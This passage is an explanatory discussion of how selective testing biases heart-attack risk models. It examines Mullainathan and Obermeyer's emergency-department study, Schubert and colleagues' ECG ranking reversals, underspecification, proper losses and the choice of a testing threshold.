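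Dropping the untested patients from training leads to the 33% estimate in the example. Checking the model on a held-out set would not reveal the error, because about 33% of the tested patients in that set would also be positive.

A more elaborate fix is to train a model on the tested patients, use it to fill in the missing results, and refit it on everyone. In the example, the model would fill in 264 positives among the 810 untested men, when there are really 58. The refitted model would again give a risk of 33%, but the estimate would now appear to be based on 1,000 patients. The filled-in labels add nothing to what the first model learned from the tested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer add that these labels bias any comparison with doctors against the doctors. If the analyst assumes that doctors know nothing beyond the record, every disagreement between doctor and model counts as the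 doctor's mistake.

### A model of who benefits from testing

In their 2022 heart-attack study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer try to work with selective labels without any of these repairs. Their data come from a large urban academic hospital consistently ranked among the ten best in the US. The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients, and 7,320 of the visits led to a test within ten days.

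The label is 1 if a tested patient had a stent or bypass within the same ten days. The reasoning is that a cardiologist should not put someone through emergency catheterization unless she has already decided to treat any blockage she finds. (The previous section covers the weaknesses of treatment as a label.) A 0 does not always mean that someone looked at the arteries, because 4,240 of the 7,320 tested visits involved a stress test and no catheterization (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021, *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error*).

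The 16,405 features summarize the patient's previous two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs, plus demographics and the main symptom at triage. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out ECG and troponin results from the visit itself, because whether a patient has those results depends on whether somebody already suspected a heart problem.

They then fitted two kinds of model. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. LASSO is a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which helps when there are three times as many features as tested visits. One model of each kind predicts treatment among tested patients. Another pair predicts adverse events within 30 days among untested patients, a much larger group whose later health was at least partly recorded. A final regression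 combines the four predictions into one estimate of the chance that a test would lead to treatment, so the estimate draws on data from untested patients without making up test results for them.

The working paper's introduction gives the split between training and held-out data as two thirds and one third, but its methods section gives it as 75% and 25%. The held-out results cover 61,965 visits, or 25% of the total, which supports the second version. The appendix divides the 75% further, into 70% for fitting the four models and 5% for combining them.

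### Tests that found nothing to treat

The model separated high-risk from low-risk patients well among tested patients in the held-out data. About 1% of tests led to treatment in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also report results by fifths of predicted risk, with cut-offs set among the tested patients.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year gained | Share of all visits with a test |
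|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

The cost estimates assume prices of about $4,000 for a stress test, $28,000 for catheterization and $15,000 for a stent. They also assume that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm a blockage would cause. At the usual US threshold of $150,000 per life-year, testing looks cost-effective on average. But 62% of the tests are in groups where testing exceeds that threshold, and together those tests cost $265,114 per life-year.

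Selective labels do little to weaken this finding, because it concerns patients whom doctors did test and is based on what those tests led to. If doctors tested some apparently low-risk patients because they looked ill, the 1.1% would already include the benefit of that judgement. The assumption about the effect of treatment is more open to dispute, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried effects from 10% to 50% and still found the lowest-risk tests very poor value. Much of the waste comes from stress tests, which, according to the appendix, cost more than $450,000 per life-year even among the highest-risk patients.

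In the study, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested, and so to have a label, than other patients with the same predicted risk. The model that best predicted doctors' testing decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Mullainathan and Obermeyer take this as a sign that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to the textbook symptom. They call the evidence suggestive, since doctors may see other signs in patients with chest pain that aren't in the record. Whatever the explanation, the training data over-represent chest pain and have fewer examples of the vague symptoms for which a model might help most.

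### Ten times too many heart attacks

More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that doctors tested only 38.3% of visits in the highest-risk group, where tests often led to treatment. They may have missed heart attacks in the other 61.7%.

In the held-out data, tests led to treatment in 266 visits. The model's predictions for untested patients imply another 2,738. If those predictions were right, doctors at a leading hospital would be missing about 91% of treatable blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this number implausibly large and present it as a warning about their own model. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* suggests that emergency doctors miss far less. The study looked at Medicare patients admitted to hospital for ten high-risk conditions and checked for emergency visits in the previous nine days. After allowing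 for visits that would have happened anyway, it found a potential diagnostic error in 3.2% of cases. That figure pools ten conditions and omits patients who were never admitted, so it is only a loose check on missed heart attacks.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used ECGs to show where the excess came from. About 29% of patients had an ECG in the emergency department. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whose ECG showed ST elevation were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested, and their tests were 25 percentage points more likely to lead to treatment. Doctors were therefore using real information that the model lacked.

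They then trained a neural network on the ECG waveform together with the original prediction. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients with an ECG, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. Within a single population, adding a useful feature normally raises some predictions and lowers others, leaving the average about the same. Such a widespread fall suggests that the original model had applied the high rates of tested patients to people whom doctors had good reason not to test.

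The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the ECG. According to the appendix, the network learned from a combined outcome, using treatment for tested patients and adverse events for untested ones. It also had a marker for whether doctors tested the patient. The original model predicted treatment alone. Some of the fall may therefore come from the new outcome and from training on untested patients. The conclusion that the original model overestimated risk in untested patients still seems safe, because the count of 2,738 also supports it.

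### Judging the untested by what happened next

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore use the model only to sort patients into groups, and judge doctors' decisions by what happened to each group rather than by the model's probabilities. For untested patients, they count 30-day MACE, which here means a delayed diagnosis of a heart attack confirmed by a positive troponin, a dangerous arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, or death. If doctors had good private reasons to think these patients were safe, such events should be rare whatever the model predicted. This test works even if the sorting is inaccurate, because a bad model would only fail to find groups with many events.

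Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an event, below the 2% threshold for considering a test. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had an event. That group holds only 0.15% of the untested patients, or roughly 90 visits and 14 events in the held-out data. The group with the next-highest predicted risk is five times as large and had an event rate of 6.8%, so the finding does not depend on those 14 events alone.

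These patients were in danger, but they were not necessarily having a heart attack when they came in. A man with diseased arteries can go home on Monday without a blockage and have his first heart attack three weeks later. A test might have shown the disease, but the doctor who sent him home would not have missed a heart attack. The count also includes deaths from any cause, and in the riskiest quarter of the scale, 3.3% of untested patients died within 30 days. A further check that leaves out other deaths is more reassuring. In the same quarter, 4.9% had a confirmed heart attack or dangerous arrhythmia, well above 2%.

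A doctor may also see the risk but decide against catheterization because the patient is frail. The study had already excluded the oldest patients, those in nursing homes, and those with conditions such as dementia or metastatic cancer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also removed untested patients with a positive troponin or a diagnosis of heart damage at the visit, assuming that the doctor knew about the problem and had a reason not to pursue it. The remaining high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, compared with 57.8 for tested patients, and were ten years younger than the patients with known contraindications.

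Records never capture all frailty, so they also looked for signs that the doctor had suspected a heart attack. Even a patient too frail for a stent should have an ECG if his doctor suspects one, because the result guides drugs and monitoring. In the riskiest quarter, 19% of all patients had no stress test, catheterization or ECG, and 4.3% of those had an adverse event. Among untested patients in that quarter, the rate was 6.6% for those without a troponin test and 7.5% overall. Doctors' private knowledge therefore explains some of the excess, but a good deal of it remains.

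This deals with frailty better than it deals with other illnesses. A patient with severe pneumonia may have no ECG because the diagnosis seems obvious, and may then die of the pneumonia. Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the analysis without patients admitted with an uncertain diagnosis, and the adverse event rate in the top two groups barely changed (8.4% instead of 8.3%). That makes it less likely that doctors had suspected a heart attack without saying so, but the adverse events could still include deaths from the illness they did diagnose.

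The data come from one health system, and an unaffiliated hospital stands two blocks away. If a patient went there with a heart attack the following week, the study missed it unless he died, since deaths came from Social Security records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore regard their event rates as lower bounds. The data also omit tests done at the second hospital, so an unknown number of patients who left the first hospital and had a stress test there are counted as untested.

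### Shifts that test more

The best evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for a natural experiment in the hospital's shift schedule. A triage nurse who notices that a patient is sweating and tells the doctor can affect whether the patient is tested, and some triage teams lead to more tests than others. Patients are seen by whichever team is working when they happen to arrive. The data cover 3,951 shifts, with about 62 patients each.

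For each patient, they calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift. They then compared patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts, adjusting for predicted risk, year, week, day and hour. Age, sex, race, income and cardiac risk factors were similar across shifts, and predicted risk differed too little to matter much.

On average, deaths over the following year did not differ detectably between high-testing and low-testing shifts. But among the riskiest fifth of patients, deaths were about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a relative fall of 32%. (These figures are from Obermeyer's lecture slides. The paper's results section has 2.6 points and 34%.) If doctors had been leaving high-risk patients untested for good reasons, extra tests should not have helped them. The comparison between shifts is stronger evidence than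 the adverse events because it involves similar patients who had different chances of being tested.

It depends on the assumption that triage teams affect survival only through heart tests. But a team that notices sweating may also notice sepsis, and treating sepsis improves survival without a heart test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that general alertness should help patients at all levels of cardiac risk, whereas they found a benefit only in the riskiest fifth. That is a fair point, but this group also had by far the highest death rate (7.7% within a year, against 1.6% overall), so better care of any kind would be easiest to detect in them.

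The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. Its cost calculations assume that one heart attack in five is fatal and that treatment removes a quarter of the harm. If 43% of extra tests led to treatment, as in the riskiest fifth, 100 extra tests should prevent about two deaths. In the study's widest comparison of shifts, doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients on high-testing shifts and 5.8% on low-testing ones, a difference of 26.5 tests per 100 patients. For those extra tests to prevent 2.5 deaths, every 100 tests would have to prevent more than nine deaths.

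Even that is probably too generous, because the ranking of shifts behind the 26.5 points includes each patient's own test. An average shift has fewer than two tests, so a single test can move it up the ranking. When the ranking leaves out the patient's own test, the gap for a high-risk patient on a Monday evening is only 3.1 points (16.8% against 19.9%). A diagnosis also brings drugs and closer follow-up, which may account for some of the benefit. Chance could account for more, since the estimate behind the mortality result is −0.43 with a standard error of 0.20, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. It is reasonable to believe that testing helped some high-risk patients, but the evidence is too uncertain to plan around a one-third cut in deaths.

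The shifts also provide no information about patients whom even the keenest team would never test.

### How many patients doctors should have tested

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates of under-testing vary widely. In the August 2021 revision of the working paper, they estimate that the number of patients who should have been tested but were not is 61% of the number tested. The April 2023 revision gives a range from 15.6% to 99.5%. For the low figure, they suppose that every patient in the riskiest fifth arrives on a high-testing shift, which raises that group's testing rate from 18.1% to 32.3%. This calculation uses the ranking of shifts that includes patients' own tests, so it may be less conservative than it looks. For the high figure, they apply the value of testing in tested patients directly to the untested. They call this step naive, and it is close to the imputation that produced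 2,738 missed positives.

Under the low figure, an efficient hospital would do 47% fewer tests in total, and 29% of its tests would be on patients who currently go untested. The evidence for cutting low-value tests is much stronger than the evidence for testing these additional patients.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, the researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits from a national sample of Medicare claims. Doctors tested 4.4% of those patients, and 12.4% of those tested were treated. By the $150,000 standard, 52.6% of tests were poor value, close to the result at the single hospital. The Medicare evidence for under-testing is weaker because the claims lack troponin results to confirm a diagnosis, ECG records to show what doctors suspected, and the arrival times needed to repeat the shift comparison.

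Mullainathan and Obermeyer report adverse events in 5.3% of all untested Medicare patients. Their figures for the untested patients at highest predicted risk, 3.8% with a diagnosed event and a further 1.5% who died, add up to the same 5.3%. Either one of these figures is for a different group from the one named, or the model did not identify untested patients with more events than average. In an older and sicker population where the average rate is already above 5%, exceeding the 2% threshold is weak evidence of a missed heart attack.

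## How selective testing can reverse a model's ranking of risk

In a 2026 preprint, Schubert and colleagues argue that selective testing can cause a model to rank untested patients in the wrong order, as well as overestimate their risk. A practitioner could correct overestimates by scaling the predictions down, but that would leave the order unchanged. Schubert and colleagues trained models that ranked catheterized patients well. Among untested patients, the same models tended to give lower scores to the people who went on to have a heart attack or die.

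Suppose doctors send two men for catheterization. One has an ECG with obvious signs of a heart attack, which is reason enough to send him. The other has a normal ECG. Doctors rarely catheterize people with normal ECGs, so something else must have alarmed them, such as a rising troponin or pain when he climbed stairs. Among catheterized patients, a normal ECG therefore tends to go with strong evidence of disease from another source. A model trained on these patients that has only the ECG can learn to treat a normal result as a bad sign, although it is mildly reassuring for most people in the emergency department.

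Epidemiologists call this collider bias. When two things both lead to testing, they become linked among tested patients even if they are unrelated in everyone else.

### Disease that does not show on the ECG

Schubert and colleagues call an outcome recoverable if a model can infer it from its inputs. ACS is only partly recoverable from an ECG, because a completely blocked artery often changes the trace but unstable angina may leave it normal.

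The label y is 1 if a patient has disease that the ECG can reveal (v = 1), disease that it can't (u = 1), or both. In the simplest case, u is independent of the ECG x, so the probability π that u = 1 is the same for every x. As before, t = 1 if doctors test the patient. Among patients with the same ECG, doctors test a fraction a(x) of those with hidden disease (u = 1) and a fraction b(x) of those without it.

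Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hidden disease, meaning the number of patients who have it for each one who does not:

- among the tested: π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)
- among the untested: π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

If hidden disease produces other symptoms that worry doctors, a(x) is larger than b(x). Hidden disease is then more common among tested patients than in the whole population, and less common among untested patients. The distortion is greatest where b(x) is small, which happens when the ECG looks normal and gives doctors no reason to test.

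Schubert and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which x is spread evenly from 0, for a normal-looking ECG, to 1, for a clearly abnormal one. Hidden disease affects about 32% of patients and makes up 70% of all disease. Among patients without hidden disease, the chance of detectable disease rises from 5% at x = 0 to 35% at x = 1. Doctors also notice a warning sign that is missing from the model's data and is present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of those without. They test 90% of patients who have the sign, whatever the ECG looks like. Among patients without the sign, they test 5% at x = 0, rising to 90% at x = 1.

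At x = 0, doctors test 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 81.5% of patients with hidden disease and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the others. The ratio a/b is about 6. It raises the odds of hidden disease among the tested from 0.47 to 2.8, or from 32% to 74%. Among the untested, the odds fall to 0.10, or 9%. At x = 1, doctors test 90% of everyone, so a and b are equal and testing changes nothing. For 1,000 patients at each end of the scale, the simulation's settings imply these counts:

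| | Normal ECG (x = 0) | Abnormal ECG (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden disease | 318 | 318 |
| Detectable disease | 34 | 239 |
| Tested | 351 | 900 |
| Diseased among the tested | 264 (75%) | 501 (56%) |
| Diseased among the untested | 88 of 649 (14%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

In the whole population, patients with an abnormal ECG have a higher risk than those with a normal one (56% against 35%), but among tested patients they have a lower risk. A model that fits the tested patients perfectly will therefore rank an untested patient with a normal ECG as higher risk than an untested patient with an abnormal ECG, even though the patient with the abnormal ECG is four times as likely to be ill.

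Among tested patients, the share with detectable disease still changes in the right direction, rising from 1% at x = 0 to 24% at x = 1. But the share with hidden disease falls from 74% to 32%, and this larger change determines the ranking.

### How strong the selection has to be

The simulation also has a setting for how selectively doctors test, from 0 (they test half of all patients at random) to 1 (the policy above). Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal scores directly from the known probabilities, so none of the errors come from a small sample or a badly fitted model.

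Under mild selection, the AUC among untested patients rose slightly, because testing had removed many of the hidden cases that nobody could have predicted from the ECG. The AUC fell sharply beyond a setting of about 0.4, dropped below 0.5 near a setting of 0.6, and reached 0.38 under the full policy. At 0.6, by the same arithmetic as above, tested patients with the most normal and the most abnormal ECGs have the same 56% risk.

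The researchers then kept the full policy in place and varied the share of cases that were hidden. The ranking fell below chance once hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of the total. A score for detectable disease alone stayed above chance in both experiments.

These turning points depend on the simulation's invented settings. Doctors in the simulation test about 63% of patients, whereas an emergency department catheterizes only a few in a hundred. Rare testing can still badly distort the training data, even though it leaves the untested group close to the general population. Suppose doctors catheterize 20% of patients with hidden disease and a normal ECG, and 1% of other patients with a normal ECG. Compared with all patients who have a normal ECG, the odds of hidden disease are then 20 times as high among the tested and 0.81 times as high among the untested.

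A common remedy for unrepresentative training data is to give more weight to patients who resemble the missing ones. Schubert and colleagues tried this in ten runs with 30,000 simulated training patients each. When they estimated each patient's chance of testing from the ECG alone, the AUC among the untested stayed at 0.378. This is expected from the table, because every tested patient with x = 0 gets the same weight, so the share of them with disease is still 75% after weighting.

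The AUC rose to 0.638 when the weights used the true chance of testing, which depends on the hidden warning sign. At x = 0, these weights are 19 for a tested patient without the sign and 1/9 for one with it, which lowers the weighted disease rate among tested patients to 14%, the same as among the untested. The practitioner could use these weights only if somebody had recorded the sign.

### Three models that worked only on catheterized patients

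Schubert and colleagues looked for the effect in real patients using a heart-attack dataset that links ECGs from a US emergency department to later tests, treatment and deaths. Anderson, Li and colleagues released the dataset in *Assessing Heart Attack Risk in the Emergency Department Using ECG Waveforms* (2023) through Nightingale Open Science, a project that publishes de-identified medical data for machine learning. The catheterized group has 4,818 ECGs from 2,157 patients. The untested group, who had neither catheterization nor a stress test within ten days, has 102,925 ECGs from 42,671 patients.

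The researchers started with three ECG foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on big collections of ECGs. They trained these models further on catheterized patients to predict revascularization within ten days. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers compared the models' scores for these patients with what happened to them over the next 30 days.

| Model | Revascularization, catheterized | MACE, untested | Troponin-positive MACE, untested | Death, untested |
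|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.497 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.385 | 0.387 |

(All figures are AUCs.)

A hospital that used ECGFlow's scores to decide whom to call back would have done better by choosing patients at random. All three networks performed below chance for MACE, so a quirk of one architecture is unlikely to be the cause. ST-MEM was close to 0.5, however, so its scores were nearly uninformative rather than strongly reversed.

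### Changing what the model learns to predict

If hidden disease causes the reversal, it should disappear when a model is trained only on disease that shows on the ECG. The Nightingale data do not separate the types of ACS, so Schubert and colleagues used a public dataset from a hospital in Chongqing, China. It holds 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients who had catheterization between 2015 and 2024, with a diagnosis for each type of ACS. In this dataset, OMI means an artery with no or almost no flow past the blockage.

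Half of the Chongqing ECGs used for training came from patients with ACS, and 70% of those ECGs had a diagnosis of unstable angina. The share of hidden disease in the simulation also happens to be 70%, although ECGs may detect some unstable angina.

The researchers trained a separate model for each diagnosis, froze it, and applied it to the Nightingale patients.

| Training target | Same target, Chongqing | Revascularization, catheterized | MACE, catheterized | MACE, untested |
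|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any ACS | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, 30-day MACE rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest OMI scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. From the lowest to the highest tenth of unstable-angina scores, it fell from 34.3% to 5.7%. For the model that predicted any ACS, the rate was higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle. Schubert and colleagues think this model had learned both real signs of a heart attack and a false association between normal ECGs and disease.

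A developer who tested these models only on catheterized patients would have picked the wrong one. The any-ACS model was the best of the five at predicting revascularization in that group but close to useless for ranking untested patients by risk.

### Other explanations for the reversal

The results fit the theory well, but they could also have more mundane explanations. The published comparison evaluates the three models trained on revascularization against stents and bypasses in one group of patients and against MACE in the other. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in outcome rather than the change in patients, because these models were never trained to predict MACE.

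The Chongqing models allow a cleaner comparison, because Schubert and colleagues report MACE for them in both groups. The unstable-angina model was already below chance among catheterized patients, at 0.402, so about half of its shortfall from 0.5 among untested patients was also present among tested ones. This could be because unstable angina is defined as ACS without a significant rise in troponin, while 95% of the catheterized patients who had MACE had troponin-positive ACS. A model that gives high scores to unstable angina will tend to give low scores to troponin-positive ACS, even if doctors test everybody.

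Frailty may matter too. *Relevance of frailty in patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome (ACS)* covers 5.9 million German hospital admissions between 2005 and 2022. Doctors catheterized or invasively treated 47.0% of the frailest patients and 70.6% of the least frail. Cardiovascular Business' *More vulnerable, but still treatable* reports another study that found a wider gap. In that study, doctors catheterized 11.9% of ACS patients at high risk of frailty and 65.8% of those at low risk, and placed stents in 5.9% and 40.3%. Cardiologists call the general tendency for guideline care to become less common as a patient's estimated risk of death rises the "risk-treatment paradox" (*The risk-treatment paradox in acute coronary syndrome patients*).

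Suppose an old, failing heart leaves marks on the ECG. Among catheterized patients, those with such marks would receive fewer stents, either because their arteries turned out not to be the problem or because the cardiologist judged them too weak. The model would correctly learn to score such ECGs low. Many people with the same marks are never catheterized, and they die at a high rate. Their deaths would push the AUC below 0.5 even if none of them had hidden coronary disease. The idea that an ECG carries information about death in general is not unusual. *Electrocardiogram-based machine learning for risk stratification* (2025), for example, set out to use ECG features to predict death from any cause in patients with chest pain.

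The Nightingale results partly support this account. Two of the three revascularization models predicted death worse than they predicted troponin-positive MACE, and the third predicted both about equally badly. If missed heart attacks were causing the reversal, it would probably be clearer for MACE than for death.

The untested patients were also very ill. Within 30 days, 12.7% had MACE and 4.6% died, close to the 5.4% death rate among catheterized patients. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study, which excluded untested patients with known heart damage, the adverse event rate was 1.1%. The Nightingale patients had all had an ECG, so they were a more worrying group to begin with. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the events happened to people whose doctors knew they were gravely ill and had a reason not to catheterize them. Schubert and colleagues accept that MACE can happen without missed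 ACS. It is also possible that most missed ACS never leads to MACE.

Frailty explains the Chongqing results less easily, since those labels are diagnoses and do not depend on whether a patient received a stent. But the contrast between targets is less informative than it looks, because reversing the unstable-angina scores gives an AUC for MACE of 0.690, almost the same as for the OMI and STEMI models. All of these models may be measuring roughly the same thing, how abnormal the ECG looks, with the unstable-angina model giving more abnormal ECGs lower scores.

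The NSTEMI result also fits the theory poorly. Schubert and colleagues had listed NSTEMI with unstable angina as a condition that might be hard to detect from an ECG, yet the NSTEMI model did nearly as well as the STEMI model. Performance may depend on whether heart muscle has died rather than on whether the disease shows on the ECG. And since every Chongqing patient had catheterization, the AUC of 0.618 for unstable angina may be a result of selection, so it can't establish how much of the disease an ECG reveals.

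The revascularization models ranked untested patients badly on every outcome the researchers tried, so practitioners should not use them on such patients, whatever the cause. The remedy does depend on the cause. If the cause is frailty, adding age and other illnesses to the model might help, whereas hidden coronary disease calls for predicting a different target or adding the symptoms that led doctors to test.

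### Evidence that could settle it

The easiest check would be to score the three revascularization models against MACE among catheterized patients. If they are below chance there too, the change of outcome from revascularization to MACE explains much of the result. The researchers could also repeat the analysis on younger untested patients with normal troponin and no serious illness. If the reversal disappeared in this group, that would suggest frailty and known disease were causing it.

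Comparing the hospital's shifts could also help test whether selection causes the reversal. On shifts where doctors test more freely, their decision to test a patient with a normal ECG should be a weaker sign that something else alarmed them. If selection is the cause, a model trained on patients tested on those shifts should rank risk more accurately than one trained on patients from stricter shifts, although there may be too few catheterizations to detect the difference.

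An even better test would use patients whose diagnosis does not depend on catheterization. *Novel machine learning fusion architectures integrating electrocardiogram representations* uses ECGs from people taken to hospital by ambulance with chest pain in three US cities. Its training set has an outcome for all 5,916 patients, of whom 901 (15.2%) had ACS and 411 (6.9%) had OMI. Someone could train a model on the catheterized patients in such a cohort and test it on the rest, although the reviewers who assigned the diagnoses would still have had less evidence for patients without a catheterization. CT scans of the coronary arteries in a random sample of untested patients would largely avoid that problem and give the most convincing answer.

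### The cost of an easier target

Schubert and colleagues advise developers to choose a target that the model's inputs can reveal, and to check the model on people outside the tested group. For an ECG model, this favours OMI over ACS as the target. They expect the same problem in breast imaging. Some early cancers leave calcium specks on a mammogram, but invasive lobular cancer can be invisible on one, so a model trained on every biopsy-confirmed cancer may learn partly from women whom doctors referred for reasons not visible in the image. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) gives similar advice, based on work on recovery after cardiac arrest. It argues that better modelling of missing labels does not remove the basic difficulty, and that developers should look for a different quantity to predict that is still useful to the people making decisions.

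*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) uses the same Nightingale data but evaluates models that predict MACE. This gives untested patients a label too, although treatment has distorted it.

Choosing OMI as the label leaves out many patients with real disease. Unstable angina made up 35.4% of the German ACS admissions, and in the ambulance cohort more than half of the patients with ACS did not have OMI. A low score from an OMI model is therefore no evidence against unstable angina, and staff would need to know that before treating it as reassuring. The practitioner would have to either add symptoms and troponin to the model to cover patients with ACS but no OMI, or leave those patients to the doctors.

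An OMI label is also subject to selection because it comes from catheterized patients. In the simulation, detectable disease is unrelated to the extra warning sign, but real patients with a blocked artery often have severe pain, which makes doctors more likely to test them. The model's ranking may still be valid despite this selection, as the AUC of 0.709 suggests, but its probabilities may not be accurate.

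Even in the simulation, where the detectable target ranks patients as well as the ideal weights do, its probabilities are less accurate for disease as a whole (an average squared error of 0.214 against 0.183). At x = 0, the model predicts a 1.3% risk, but 14% of untested patients with that ECG have the disease. With a 2% risk threshold, it would recommend testing none of them.

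## Fitting the model and choosing the risk threshold

Suppose the practitioner has chosen a label and a set of patients, whatever their faults. She doesn't know the true process that links a patient's features, x, to a heart attack, so she can't write it down as a formula. Instead, she picks a broad family of functions that each turn x into a predicted risk, and searches it for the function that best fits her past patients. Gradient boosting and LASSO, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer used, each search one such family.

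### Minimizing the average loss

The loss function defines what "best" means. For n training patients, fitting looks for the function f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Two common losses are the log loss and the squared loss. If the model predicts a risk p, the log loss is −log p for a patient with y = 1 and −log(1 − p) for a patient with y = 0. The squared loss is (y − p)², and its average over patients is called the Brier score.

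For the ten invented patients, the average log loss is 0.27 on the four training patients and 0.61 on the six held-out ones. Giving every held-out patient a risk of 33% would score 0.64, so the model is only slightly better than a constant prediction, even though it ranks those patients perfectly. Unlike the AUC, the log loss depends on the size of the predicted risks as well as their order. Halving the model's predictions lowers the held-out loss to 0.50.

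Both losses share a property that makes them suitable for estimating risk. Suppose a fraction q of the patients with the same x have y = 1, and the model must give all of them one prediction p. Their average loss, and its slope as p increases, are

- log loss: −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), with slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p))
- squared loss: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², with slope 2(p − q)

Each slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the average loss is smallest at p = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Absolute error, the distance between y and p, is not proper. In a group where 12% have a blockage, the average absolute error is 0.12 + 0.76p, which is smallest at p = 0, so a model fitted to minimize it would assign every patient in the group a risk of zero.

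Of the two proper losses, log loss is more sensitive to differences between small risks. If a patient who is having a heart attack gets a prediction of 0.1% instead of 1%, the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the squared loss rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. Log loss is therefore the more natural choice when decisions depend on such differences.

Even a proper loss can't correct for faulty labels or for doctors' choice of whom to test.

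### Models that tie on held-out patients

Held-out testing estimates a model's average performance on patients like those in the past data. It can't show how the model makes its predictions, and many different functions may perform equally well on the same test.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a neural network's starting values. Better labels would not necessarily help, because the models may differ only in situations that are rare in the data.

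Their closest example to the heart-attack problem is predicting acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 neural networks, five from different random starts for each of three closely related designs. On ordinary test data the networks scored similarly, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-recall measure suited to rare outcomes.

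Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which hospitals usually measure in a routine morning panel. Doctors order extra samples at other hours for patients they are worried about, so a network can pick up risk from the timing of a test as well as from its result. The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more across the 15 networks. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

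D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall is expected, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carried real information. The spread is harder to explain. In a preliminary check, a network trained without the time stamp did just as well on ordinary test data, so the reliance on timing was unnecessary. For a heart-attack model, the hour and number of troponin tests would be obvious things to alter in the same way.

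It is less clear how often tied models disagree about actual patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on a single medical model exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions, and reports that combining several models and abstaining in some cases reduces the problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a gap between a random forest and a logistic regression in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, at least one pair showed a gap in 42.4% of subgroups, but this larger figure partly reflects differences in quality, because some of the five were not close to tied. For predictions of reoffending, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, even when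 many tied models exist.

The practitioner can at least retrain her model with a few different random starts and count how many patients switch sides of the risk threshold between versions. Averaging the versions steadies the predictions, but D'Amour and colleagues caution that an average that includes badly behaved models may do worse on altered records than a single carefully chosen model.

### From costs to a threshold

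A predicted risk doesn't say what to do. Let c_FP be the cost of testing a patient who is not having a heart attack, and c_FN the cost of failing to test one who is. If the patient's risk is p, testing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and not testing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Testing is the better choice when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, which is the same as p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. The 2% threshold that Mullainathan and Obermeyer took from existing chest-pain rules implies that a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. For patients right at that threshold, someone who uses it accepts 49 needless tests for each useful one.

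c_FN is easy to overstate. It should include only what the patient loses by not being tested, which is less than the full harm of a heart attack because treatment prevents only part of that harm. Suppose the full harm is 99 times the cost of a false alarm, but treatment would avert a quarter of it, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume. The ratio then falls to about 25 to 1, and the threshold rises from 1% to 3.9%.

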